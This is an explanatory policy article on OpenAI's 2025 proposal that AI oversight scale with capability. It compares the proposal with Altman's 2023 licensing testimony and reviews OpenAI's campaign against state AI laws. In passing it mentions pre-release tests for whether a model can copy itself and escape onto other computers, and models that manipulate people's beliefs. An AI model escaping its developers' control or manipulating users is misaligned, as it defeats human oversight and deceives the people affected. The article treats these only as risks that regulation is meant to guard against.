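# OpenAI's proposal for public oversight that scales with AI capability

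## What did OpenAI propose, and where did the idea come from?

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI published a short policy statement on its website, *AI progress and recommendations*, arguing that public oversight of AI should keep pace with what the technology can do. OpenAI said that AI at about the level of late 2025 should face very little new regulation, but that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, would need close work with the governments of several countries. The US Congress had passed no general AI law at the time, and several states had begun to pass their own.

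The first half of the post is mostly forecast. OpenAI wrote that within a few years AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and it expected systems that can do days or weeks of work soon. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028. It also expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" because the way people live changes slowly. The company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. It raised the possibility of the whole field slowing down as it neared recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one.

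OpenAI made five recommendations. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models of their time (frontier models), should agree on shared safety principles. Public oversight and accountability should be "commensurate with capabilities". Governments should help build an "AI resilience ecosystem" modeled on cybersecurity. Labs and governments should keep measuring AI's effects. Adults should be able to use AI on their own terms within broad limits. The recommendation on public oversight (the 2025 recommendation, for short) deals with regulation and is only four paragraphs long.

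### The two cases

OpenAI began with what it called two schools of thought. The first treats AI as a "normal technology", a phrase with a scholarly argument behind it. On this view, AI spreads as the printing press and the internet did, people have time to adapt, and ordinary policy tools can handle it. OpenAI thought this view roughly fit AI at "around today's capability levels". It concluded that most developers, open-source models and "almost all deployments" should face minimal new burdens "relative to what already exists".

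OpenAI was not asking for exemption from existing law, which by November 2025 included some state AI laws, though it did not list the laws it had in mind. The words "most" and "almost all" also allow for exceptions. These are presumably frontier labs such as OpenAI itself, since the company asked more of those labs elsewhere in the post, but OpenAI did not say so in the recommendation. For this first case, OpenAI still wanted government to promote innovation and protect the privacy of people's conversations with AI, and it wanted a partnership with federal authorities against misuse by bad actors.

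OpenAI also did not want today's AI to face a "50-state patchwork", with different rules in each American state. The usual legal remedy is federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* traces the doctrine to the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over contrary state law. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, and implied when the structure and purpose of the federal law show that Congress intended to override state law. OpenAI did not use the word "preemption" in the post or ask for a particular statute, though elsewhere it was campaigning against state AI laws.

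The second school of thought expects superintelligence to develop and spread in ways, and at a speed, that humanity has not seen before. Most of the measures from the first case still apply. But OpenAI reasoned that if society cannot adapt to such a technology in the normal way, typical regulation is unlikely to achieve much either. Developers would therefore "probably" need to work closely with the executive branch and related agencies of several countries. The company named bioterrorism and self-improving AI as two subjects for this cooperation. On bioterrorism, governments would try both to stop people from using AI to make weapons and to use AI to detect and prevent attacks.

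An executive branch is the part of a government that carries out the law, made up of a president or prime minister and the ministries and agencies under them. OpenAI did not mention legislatures or courts in this second case. But it closed by calling accountability to public institutions the "high-order bit", programmers' slang for what matters most, and added that the way to achieve it might have to differ from the past.

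The only agencies it gave as an example were the safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and the department later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy. Its staff write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and evaluate models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI gets access to models by agreement with their developers. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release. It also tests models that anyone can download. NIST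 lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026, and joint work with the British institute. The centre has since been renamed again, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements and voluntary standards among its duties. This work is useful, but it falls far short of a regulator's power to demand entry or refuse a licence.

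### What the recommendation leaves open

OpenAI's 2025 recommendation lacks details that a law would need. OpenAI gave no capability threshold, such as an amount of computing power, a test score or a list of dangerous abilities. It did not say who would decide when the second case has begun, so the decision could fall to Congress, the president, CAISI or the labs. It also attached no legal powers to the cooperation it described. "Work closely with" could mean that the agencies may inspect a model, delay its release or forbid its training, or that they may do none of these. OpenAI had given more detail in a shorter post two years earlier, though it would be unfair to expect statutory drafting in four paragraphs of a company blog post.

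The recommendation's heading also doesn't match its body. "Commensurate with capabilities" suggests that oversight increases gradually with capability, but the body describes two scenarios with nothing in between. The scenarios aren't strictly separated by capability either, since the second depends on how fast AI develops and spreads, and on whether society can keep up. It is unclear what oversight would apply to a very capable system that spread slowly, or to a less capable one that spread faster than institutions could cope with.

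The closest OpenAI came to marking where the second case begins was recursive self-improvement, which it mentioned both in that case and in the passage about slowing down. In the same post, it wrote that current systems seemed more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. If recursive self-improvement is the marker, that estimate would put AI at "today's capability levels" well on the way to the second case, even though OpenAI was recommending the treatment suited to the first.

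### The version of 2023

The idea of reserving strict oversight for AI much more powerful than current systems goes back at least to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. People often remember the hearing as the time Altman asked Congress to regulate AI, and Senator Richard Durbin remarked there that he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". The committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), confirms that Altman asked for regulation, but shows that his request was limited.

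In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman's first was a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, could take the licence away, and would enforce safety standards. His second was a set of tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. His third was independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

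Altman stated the limit when answering Senator Mazie Hirono, who could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a technology. He replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He still supported some rules for the models of 2023. In the same hearing, he called some regulation of AI's use in elections "quite wise" and said requiring labels on AI-generated images would be a great policy.

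Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where to set the threshold for licensing. Altman said the easiest way would be to base it on the amount of computing power that goes into a model, and to adjust it as algorithms become more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Small companies, open-source developers and researchers below the threshold would work under a lighter framework. Asked for examples, Altman said he would rather send a considered answer later, but he gave the Senate Judiciary Committee two: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could help create novel biological agents. The biological concern reappears in the 2025 recommendation, which treats bioterrorism as a subject for governments to coordinate on and no longer as a trigger for licensing.

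Six days after the hearing, on 22 May 2023, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the international side of the plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast frontier capabilities may grow each year. They thought the world would "likely" eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of what such an agency might one day require, and individual countries could then implement those requirements. Tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme enforceable.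 The agency would deal with existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

In the same post, OpenAI proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It judged the risks of the systems of the time "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and thought society's likely ways of handling them were appropriate. This is essentially the argument made in 2025 that AI is a normal technology.

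OpenAI used the word again on 12 June 2023, in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI wrote that future models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities should face "commensurate accountability requirements". It suggested that developers might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. To hold the licence, they might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. The government could also license the providers of computing power. OpenAI compared this to licensing in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. The proposal comes closer to a sliding scale than anything in the 2025 recommendation, because the threshold for needing a licence rises each time a more capable model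 is shown to be safe.

Altman's public tone had changed by the time he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, six months before the new post. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described the testimony as very different from his appearance two years earlier. Tech Policy Press also reported a notable shift, with Altman among several technology executives who urged a hands-off approach.

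Set side by side, the two posts compare as follows.

| | May 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power | No threshold; "most developers" and "almost all deployments" largely spared, superintelligence treated separately |
| Which body oversees | An international authority like the IAEA | No single body; executive branches and agencies of several countries, such as safety institutes |
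| Its powers | Inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set levels of security | None listed |
| Current systems | No licences or audits; existing approaches seem appropriate | Minimal new burdens; no "50-state patchwork" |

The bottom row has hardly changed. OpenAI never proposed to license the models it was selling in 2023, so the common account of a simple reversal is too strong. But "current systems" meant GPT-4 then, and by November 2025 it meant systems that, by OpenAI's own account, could outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. The exemption therefore covered more capable models than before. OpenAI could answer that the threshold was always meant to be high and that its models had not yet reached it, but neither post gives a number or a test that would let anyone outside the company check.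 The licences in the June 2023 comment were for "future generations" of the most capable models, which suggests that the frontier models of late 2025 would have been candidates.

The complaint about a patchwork of rules came up at the 2023 hearing, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, raised the possibility of different rules in Missouri and California. He argued for global coordination because companies would find it hard to train a separate model for every jurisdiction. Altman supported a global approach, citing the IAEA as precedent. The 2025 post repeats the objection to many sets of rules but no longer includes the international inspectorate.

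In November 2025, OpenAI did not mention that it had once proposed an inspectorate or explain why it had dropped the idea. The closest it came to a reason was its general claim that typical regulation will not be able to do much about a technology to which society cannot adapt in the normal way. In 2023, the company had started from much the same premise, a technology more powerful than any before it, but had concluded that such a technology needed a regulator with unusually strong powers.

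## Does the reasoning hold?

OpenAI gave its reasons in a few sentences and left some of the steps implicit. Written out, the argument behind the 2025 recommendation runs roughly as follows:

1. Society is absorbing AI at about today's capability level much as it absorbed earlier technologies, with time to adapt.
2. Where society has time to adapt, conventional policy tools work.
3. So today's AI needs very little regulation beyond what already exists.
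4. Superintelligence may develop and spread too fast for society to adapt in the normal way.
5. Where society cannot adapt in the normal way, typical regulation cannot do much either.
6. So superintelligence calls for something else, probably close cooperation between developers and the executive branches of several countries.

Today's AI could still need many new rules even if society has time to adapt to it. Conventional policy tools include regulation, and governments use crash tests, drug trials and licences for normal technologies such as cars and medicines. OpenAI's conclusion that today's AI needs few new rules also depends on existing law already covering most of what AI does, and OpenAI gave no argument for that.

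Whether typical regulation would fail against superintelligence depends on the kind of regulation. Laws that compensate people after they are harmed may well be too slow. But a licence that a developer must get before training or releasing a model can work before society has adapted, because it is meant to hold the technology back until a regulator is satisfied. OpenAI proposed such licences in 2023. They might still fail, for instance if a lab trained a model in secret or moved abroad, but OpenAI did not argue this in 2025.

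The argument also assumes that governments can regulate lightly now and more strictly later. Someone would have to notice when stricter oversight was needed, and the institutions to provide it would have to be ready by then.

There is still a good case for the recommendation. A shop that runs a customer-service chatbot creates far less risk than a lab that trains a model able to help design a pathogen, and rules strict enough for the lab would be absurd for the shop. Large firms can also absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often cannot, as OpenAI wrote in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Even Matt O'Shaughnessy, a critic of the company, agrees. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he warned that licences for training advanced models would make it hard for small businesses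 and open-source projects to compete. And governments employ few people who understand frontier models, so overseeing chatbots would leave those people less time for risks such as bioterrorism. These are good reasons to exempt small developers and ordinary uses, but much weaker reasons to exempt frontier labs, which can afford to comply and which build the systems that governments most need to watch.

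The post drew few detailed replies when it came out. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) led with the danger and called the post one of the company's starkest warnings yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* led with the pace of progress. Critics in Fortune (2026) made a harsher charge, that OpenAI's policy ideas are a cover for "regulatory nihilism", but they were responding to a paper OpenAI released in April 2026. The fullest relevant arguments come from people writing about the idea the post borrowed or about OpenAI's 2023 plan.

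### Does "normal" mean "minimal"?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the normal-technology view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important. Their main point is that a better AI model affects society only after companies build products on it, people adopt those products, and organisations change how they work. Models can improve quickly, but these later stages tend to take decades. Electric generators did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working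 hours.

This supports OpenAI's claim about how society absorbs AI. But AI spreads slowly partly because of regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns keep complex AI out of high-stakes work, and that regulators often enforce those limits, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If AI spreads slowly partly because regulators require proof that it works, the slow pace is a poor reason to forgo new regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that where new high-stakes uses appear, "we can and must regulate them".

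"AI as Normal Technology" recommends much more than minimal regulation. It supports transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. It calls regulation versus diffusion "a false tradeoff", since clear rules can speed up adoption. When the Federal Aviation Administration regulated small drones in 2016, for example, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly. The paper also cautiously supports having several regulators, ideally in competition with each other. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork, though the paper doesn't argue for fifty sets of state rules. It opposes requiring a licence to build powerful AI, because malicious actors would ignore the requirement and a few companies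 would end up with the market. This is closer to OpenAI's position in 2025 than to its position in 2023.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, the same month as OpenAI's post, gives OpenAI's two cases their best outside support. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with some of their best-known opponents, who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

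But the same article backs a good deal of oversight for the normal period. Although the two camps disagree sharply about the 2030s, both think governments should require frontier developers to be transparent about their safety measures. Both want independent auditors to evaluate systems during training and again at the end. They also want governments to build enough expertise to track the industry and to watch for any lab whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

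OpenAI's wording leaves room for duties on the few labs at the frontier, which narrows the gap between its proposal and the joint article. But the two still differ, because OpenAI asked frontier labs to agree on safety standards among themselves, while the joint article calls for compulsory transparency.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a further objection to any scheme that sorts AI into a normal phase and an abnormal one. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they are not putting technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" buckets. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many chances to intervene, and they think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Someone who mixes their view with the superintelligence view risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". This seems too hard on OpenAI, since Narayanan and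 Kapoor accept in the joint article that strong AGI within a decade would mean their own view had failed or stopped being useful. But OpenAI still needs to explain why organisations that are slow to adopt today's AI would be quick to adopt a superintelligent one. It said that change might be unprecedentedly fast but not what would remove the obstacles to adoption.

### Is AI already abnormal?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, criticizes the category from the opposite direction. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their own phones. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association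 survey, in which about 12% of doctors used AI for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They point out that much of the other use is for jobs such as transcribing dictated notes. The two figures are from roughly the same period, so much of the gap between them depends on what counts as use.

A different part of the group's argument is a stronger objection to OpenAI's position. The AI Futures Project says the adopters that matter most are the AI labs, the government and the military. Labs face little regulation and know how to use AI, so little stops them from using a new model to help build the next one. If rapid change begins in the labs, slow adoption by factories and hospitals offers little reassurance. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and that researchers at the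 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000. The gap between those figures is what one would expect on the normal-technology view, since even at OpenAI most people were using agents sparingly, but the amounts themselves are harder to reconcile with a technology that spreads slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not get AI past external bottlenecks, such as laws, institutions and the need for real-world testing. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

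### When would stricter oversight begin?

The complaint that OpenAI puts strict oversight too far off is older than the 2025 post. In May 2023 the blogger Kevin Drum responded to OpenAI's first superintelligence plan in *Should AI be regulated?*. He guessed that superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away, so a plan to regulate only that amounted to "no effective regulation at all" and exempted everything OpenAI was selling. Drum wasn't sure that AI could be regulated effectively anyway, but it bothered him that Altman looked reasonable while advocating, in practice, for an unregulated industry.

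Drum's objection applies only partly to the 2025 recommendation. OpenAI did not propose exempting current AI from the law, and it asked for measurement and for defences against misuse whichever case turned out to be right. Drum's 20-year timeline also looks much too long now. But the plan needs the trigger that OpenAI left out, however long the wait. The strict half would have no effect for decades if superintelligence were that far away, and governments have little time to prepare if it is close.

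O'Shaughnessy feared that if officials concentrated on the gravest dangers from AI, they would have no time for privacy, copyright and discrimination. In 2023, the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading developers that covered only models more powerful than any then in use. He thought this largely excused the companies from dealing with the reliability and economic risks of products they were already selling. He also doubted that superintelligence was coming at all, and much of that argument now looks wrong. For instance, he thought recent discoveries credited to AI really belonged to the scientists who had set up the problems. But his point about priorities doesn't depend on that argument. Like OpenAI's best case for its proposal, it starts from the fact that officials have limited time, which OpenAI would have them use on the gravest dangers.

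Lead time is a bigger problem for the recommendation. A testing body has to hire scarce specialists, design tests and arrange access to models before it can usefully assess one. Governments have to negotiate a treaty and find a way to verify compliance. All of this has to start before a lab finishes a superintelligent system. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing, where people now wish somebody had acted decades earlier, and argues that preparation makes sense even if the crisis is a generation away.

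Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reply to this, arguing that regulation tends to lock in categories and that early rules may lock in the wrong ones. A law that labels all insurance software high-risk would treat a program that reads scanned forms like one that decides claims. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions would discourage new ways for people to supervise AI. These are good reasons to be wary of detailed early rules, but not to delay setting up a laboratory or requiring companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor support both kinds of preparation.

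*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, turns this middle course into a strategy. Before deciding what to regulate, governments would build strong regulatory institutions, give them flexible powers, and make sure they get the information they will need. The essay describes the burden on AI companies as negligible. If that is right, OpenAI could have asked for all of this in November 2025 without giving up its view that current AI needs few rules. It asked for a resilience ecosystem and continued measurement, which help, but it did not ask for any public body to get new powers or a right to information.

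The consequences of late preparation were visible by 2026. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that people in AI policy had spent three years trying to alert the government early so that it would not overreact when serious risks appeared. It describes an administration that had begun to act without a timeline for a safety standard that would satisfy it.

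### Why the executive branch?

OpenAI didn't explain why it turned to executive branches, but it's easy to think of reasons. A president or minister can act in days, while a legislature may need years. Executives hold intelligence about weapons programmes and foreign labs that nobody could discuss in an open hearing. They also conduct foreign relations, so any international arrangement would go through them. The safety institutes are already part of the executive branch.

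Agencies mostly get their power to compel companies from legislatures. CAISI was testing models by agreement with their developers. Without a new statute, an agency in its position would largely have to ask for access, and a lab could refuse just when the matter was most serious. A government could try to use emergency powers instead, but lawmakers wrote most of those for other kinds of emergencies.

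Executives do not always act quickly, either. In *AI #170* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported that the Trump administration had indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI after the presidential adviser David Sacks and others intervened. He expected American policy to stay "maximally ad hoc". In the same issue, he noted that an Illinois bill requiring outside audits was about to become law. One postponed order proves little about executives in general, but it shows how much can depend on who is influencing the president at the time.

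The other drawback is weaker public control. O'Shaughnessy observed that fear of superintelligence pushes AI policy into security forums such as the US National Security Council and the G7. Civil-society groups, which have the most experience with AI's effects on civil rights, have no seat there. The joint article in Asterisk instead calls for news of capability trends and safety incidents to pass quickly from the companies to the public. Some secrecy about bioweapons is unavoidable. But OpenAI said that accountability to public institutions matters most, and agencies that cooperate with labs in secret could technically meet that standard while voters and legislators learned very little. A legislature could reduce the conflict by setting the agencies' powers and reporting duties in advance and letting them act quickly within those limits. The 2025 recommendation doesn't rule this out, but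 it gives legislatures no role.

### Which case describes late 2026?

OpenAI's forecasts allow a test of the scheme, because a year later AI was well past what the post called "today's capability levels". OpenAI expected that systems would "soon" do tasks that take days or weeks. Its own use of agents gives some idea of their progress. In mid-August 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of that work. This shows how heavily the researchers relied on agents, but not how long a task an agent could finish alone.

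The post forecast only "very small discoveries" for 2026, counting new knowledge that AI produces by making people more effective as well as what it finds alone. By 30 November of that year, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described AI as already accelerating scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. On the post's broad measure, that description goes further than the forecast.

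Suppose an official had to decide in December 2026 which of OpenAI's two cases covered the company's internal agents. OpenAI's statement of 30 November still treated superintelligence as a future development. Both camps in the joint Asterisk article also expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives, as industries hand over tasks one by one. The official would therefore choose the normal case and minimal new burdens.

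Self-improving AI, however, is one of the two subjects that OpenAI reserved for the second case. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists an automated AI researcher and ways to keep people in "the self-improvement loop" among the company's main goals. The researchers' heavy use of agents also suggests movement toward self-improving AI, although agents that help people with experiments still fall short of a system that produces its own successor. An official relying on this evidence would at least have to consider whether the second case applies.

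So the official would get a different answer depending on whether the test was general ability, speed of diffusion or progress towards self-improvement, and the post does not rank the three. By September 2026, OpenAI had moved to an intermediate position. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company asked that month for compulsory national rules tied to capability, with evaluations before deployment.

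## How does the recommendation relate to OpenAI's campaign against state AI laws?

OpenAI's 2025 recommendation endorsed light regulation of today's AI and federal preemption in neighbouring sentences, but gave no argument that one follows from the other. How many rules there should be is a separate question from which level of government may write them. Someone could think chatbots need few new rules and still leave each state to decide for itself, or want strict rules and prefer that Congress write all of them.

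The effect of preemption also depends on what replaces the state laws. Congress can replace them with a national rule, as it did with food labelling in 1990. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes that Congress has almost never displaced state laws without replacing them. Doing so with AI laws would be a serious problem for OpenAI's scheme. The company measured new burdens against existing law, including state laws, so removing those laws would lower the baseline. Some of them also require frontier labs to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A government would need that kind of information to tell when the stricter half of the scheme should begin.

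### From SB 1047 to the "50-state patchwork"

OpenAI objected to state rules more than a year before the post. In a letter of 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would mainly have required the largest developers to guard against catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and that federal agencies should handle them. He argued that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understood these risks, both would end up with less expertise. But he said states could write targeted rules on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and that OpenAI was ready to help. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

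On 13 March 2025, OpenAI made a submission on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, with a first proposal titled "Preemption". In the submission, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, complained of 781 AI-related state bills that year. He proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they knew about risks and letting federal agencies test models. In return, participants would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security", for which he gave SB 1047 as the example. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said that escaping "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive to participate.

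One advantage of the trade is that federal testers can use classified intelligence that no state has. But a lab would no longer have to obey state rules on catastrophic risk, and it could decline the federal tests that replaced them. Catastrophic risk is the subject on which OpenAI expected to need the most government involvement later.

Altman made the same complaint to the Senate Commerce Committee that May. PBS quoted him as saying it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with "50 different sets of regulations", and he asked for one light-touch federal framework. Some reports made his testimony sound more extreme than it was. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that Altman had called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. In the official record, the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, the question was about a "heavy handed prior approval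 government regulatory process". When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", though he feared it could go too far.

Congress was meanwhile considering a much blunter measure, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House passed by a single vote in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate's version tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants, and a late amendment shortened it to five years. According to Obsolete, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the ban would probably have displaced. The bill contained no federal rules to replace them. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "the worst of both worlds", because states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to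 remove the provision (Goodwin, 2025).

OpenAI supported preemption during this fight, but it is less clear that it supported the moratorium. Lehane posted in favour of preemption on LinkedIn shortly before the vote. Altman told the podcast *Hard Fork* that a patchwork "would probably be a real mess", and worried that technology would overtake any rulemaking that took years. OpenAI gave much the same reason in November for doubting that typical regulation could handle superintelligence. In the remarks Obsolete reports, neither man endorsed a ban with nothing in its place, and the company did not answer the outlet's request for comment. The moratorium went further than OpenAI's March proposal, which at least included a voluntary federal programme.

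After the Senate vote, OpenAI tried a different approach in California. In a letter of 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it had either signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which OpenAI had just said it would do, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. California would have chosen to defer, so this wasn't preemption. The European code contained duties similar to many that California was considering, so a lab that signed it would not have escaped much. But a CAISI agreement was voluntary, and under OpenAI's wording it would have been enough by itself. When OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, it described the country's choice as one between clear national standards and a patchwork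 of state rules.

By 6 November, OpenAI had often complained of a "patchwork" of state laws in its lobbying, but the post applied that complaint more widely. Kwon had wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks and was content for states to deal with deepfakes and hiring. Lehane complained about state bills in general but asked for relief only from those on frontier security. The 2025 recommendation applied the objection to today's technology, including almost all the ways people deploy it, which covers the subjects Kwon had left to the states. The post doesn't make clear whether OpenAI objected to any state rules on that technology or would have accepted them if all fifty states' rules matched.

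### Three more attempts at preemption

Eleven days later, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time through the annual defence bill. President Trump backed the idea the next day, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed it. The attempt failed in December, when the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, confirmed that the bill would not include preemption.

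Trump then issued an executive order. A president cannot cancel state laws, so the order works indirectly, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains. It tells the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to make states with offending laws ineligible for certain broadband money. It also tells White House advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules, except on some subjects such as child safety. The newsletter covers both the defence bill and the order but reports no statement from OpenAI on either. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) pointed to a footnote in the company's March submission that conflicts with the idea of preempting state laws by executive order. In it, Lehane had written that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

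The order still had an effect. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes what happened to Colorado's AI Act, a consumer-protection law that covers issues such as discrimination in hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it entirely three days later. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement. OpenAI did not bring the suit, but the case shows how a state can lose a law about ordinary uses of AI before Congress has passed anything on the subject.

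The third attempt combined an override of state laws with federal rules for AI developers. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk or face fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce those standards. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing minimum for state laws into a federal maximum.

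This draft avoids the moratorium's worst problem, because it would replace the state laws it displaced with binding duties. It also divides federal and state responsibilities almost the opposite way from the 2025 recommendation. States would keep their power over how people use and deploy AI, so the patchwork OpenAI had complained about in November could have kept growing. Roll Call records no reaction from the company. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a policy agenda that backed a comprehensive federal framework but didn't address the draft. By then it was also supporting some state safety laws as a step towards a national one.

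### Leading the Future

Much of the suspicion about OpenAI's motives comes from political money that the company says was not its own. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched Leading the Future, a network built around a super PAC, with more than $100 million in initial backing. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly politicians in both parties, in Washington and the states, and oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead in AI. Adam Kovacevich, the head of a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that the network's founders were responding to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation.

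According to election filings described by Gizmodo, Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future in 2025, and the same amount to a super PAC that supports Trump. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's main super PAC had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026. The couple's $25 million is about a third of that total. The network and its non-profit arm, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. The network also spent millions opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's frontier safety law.

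On 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said that it neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations".

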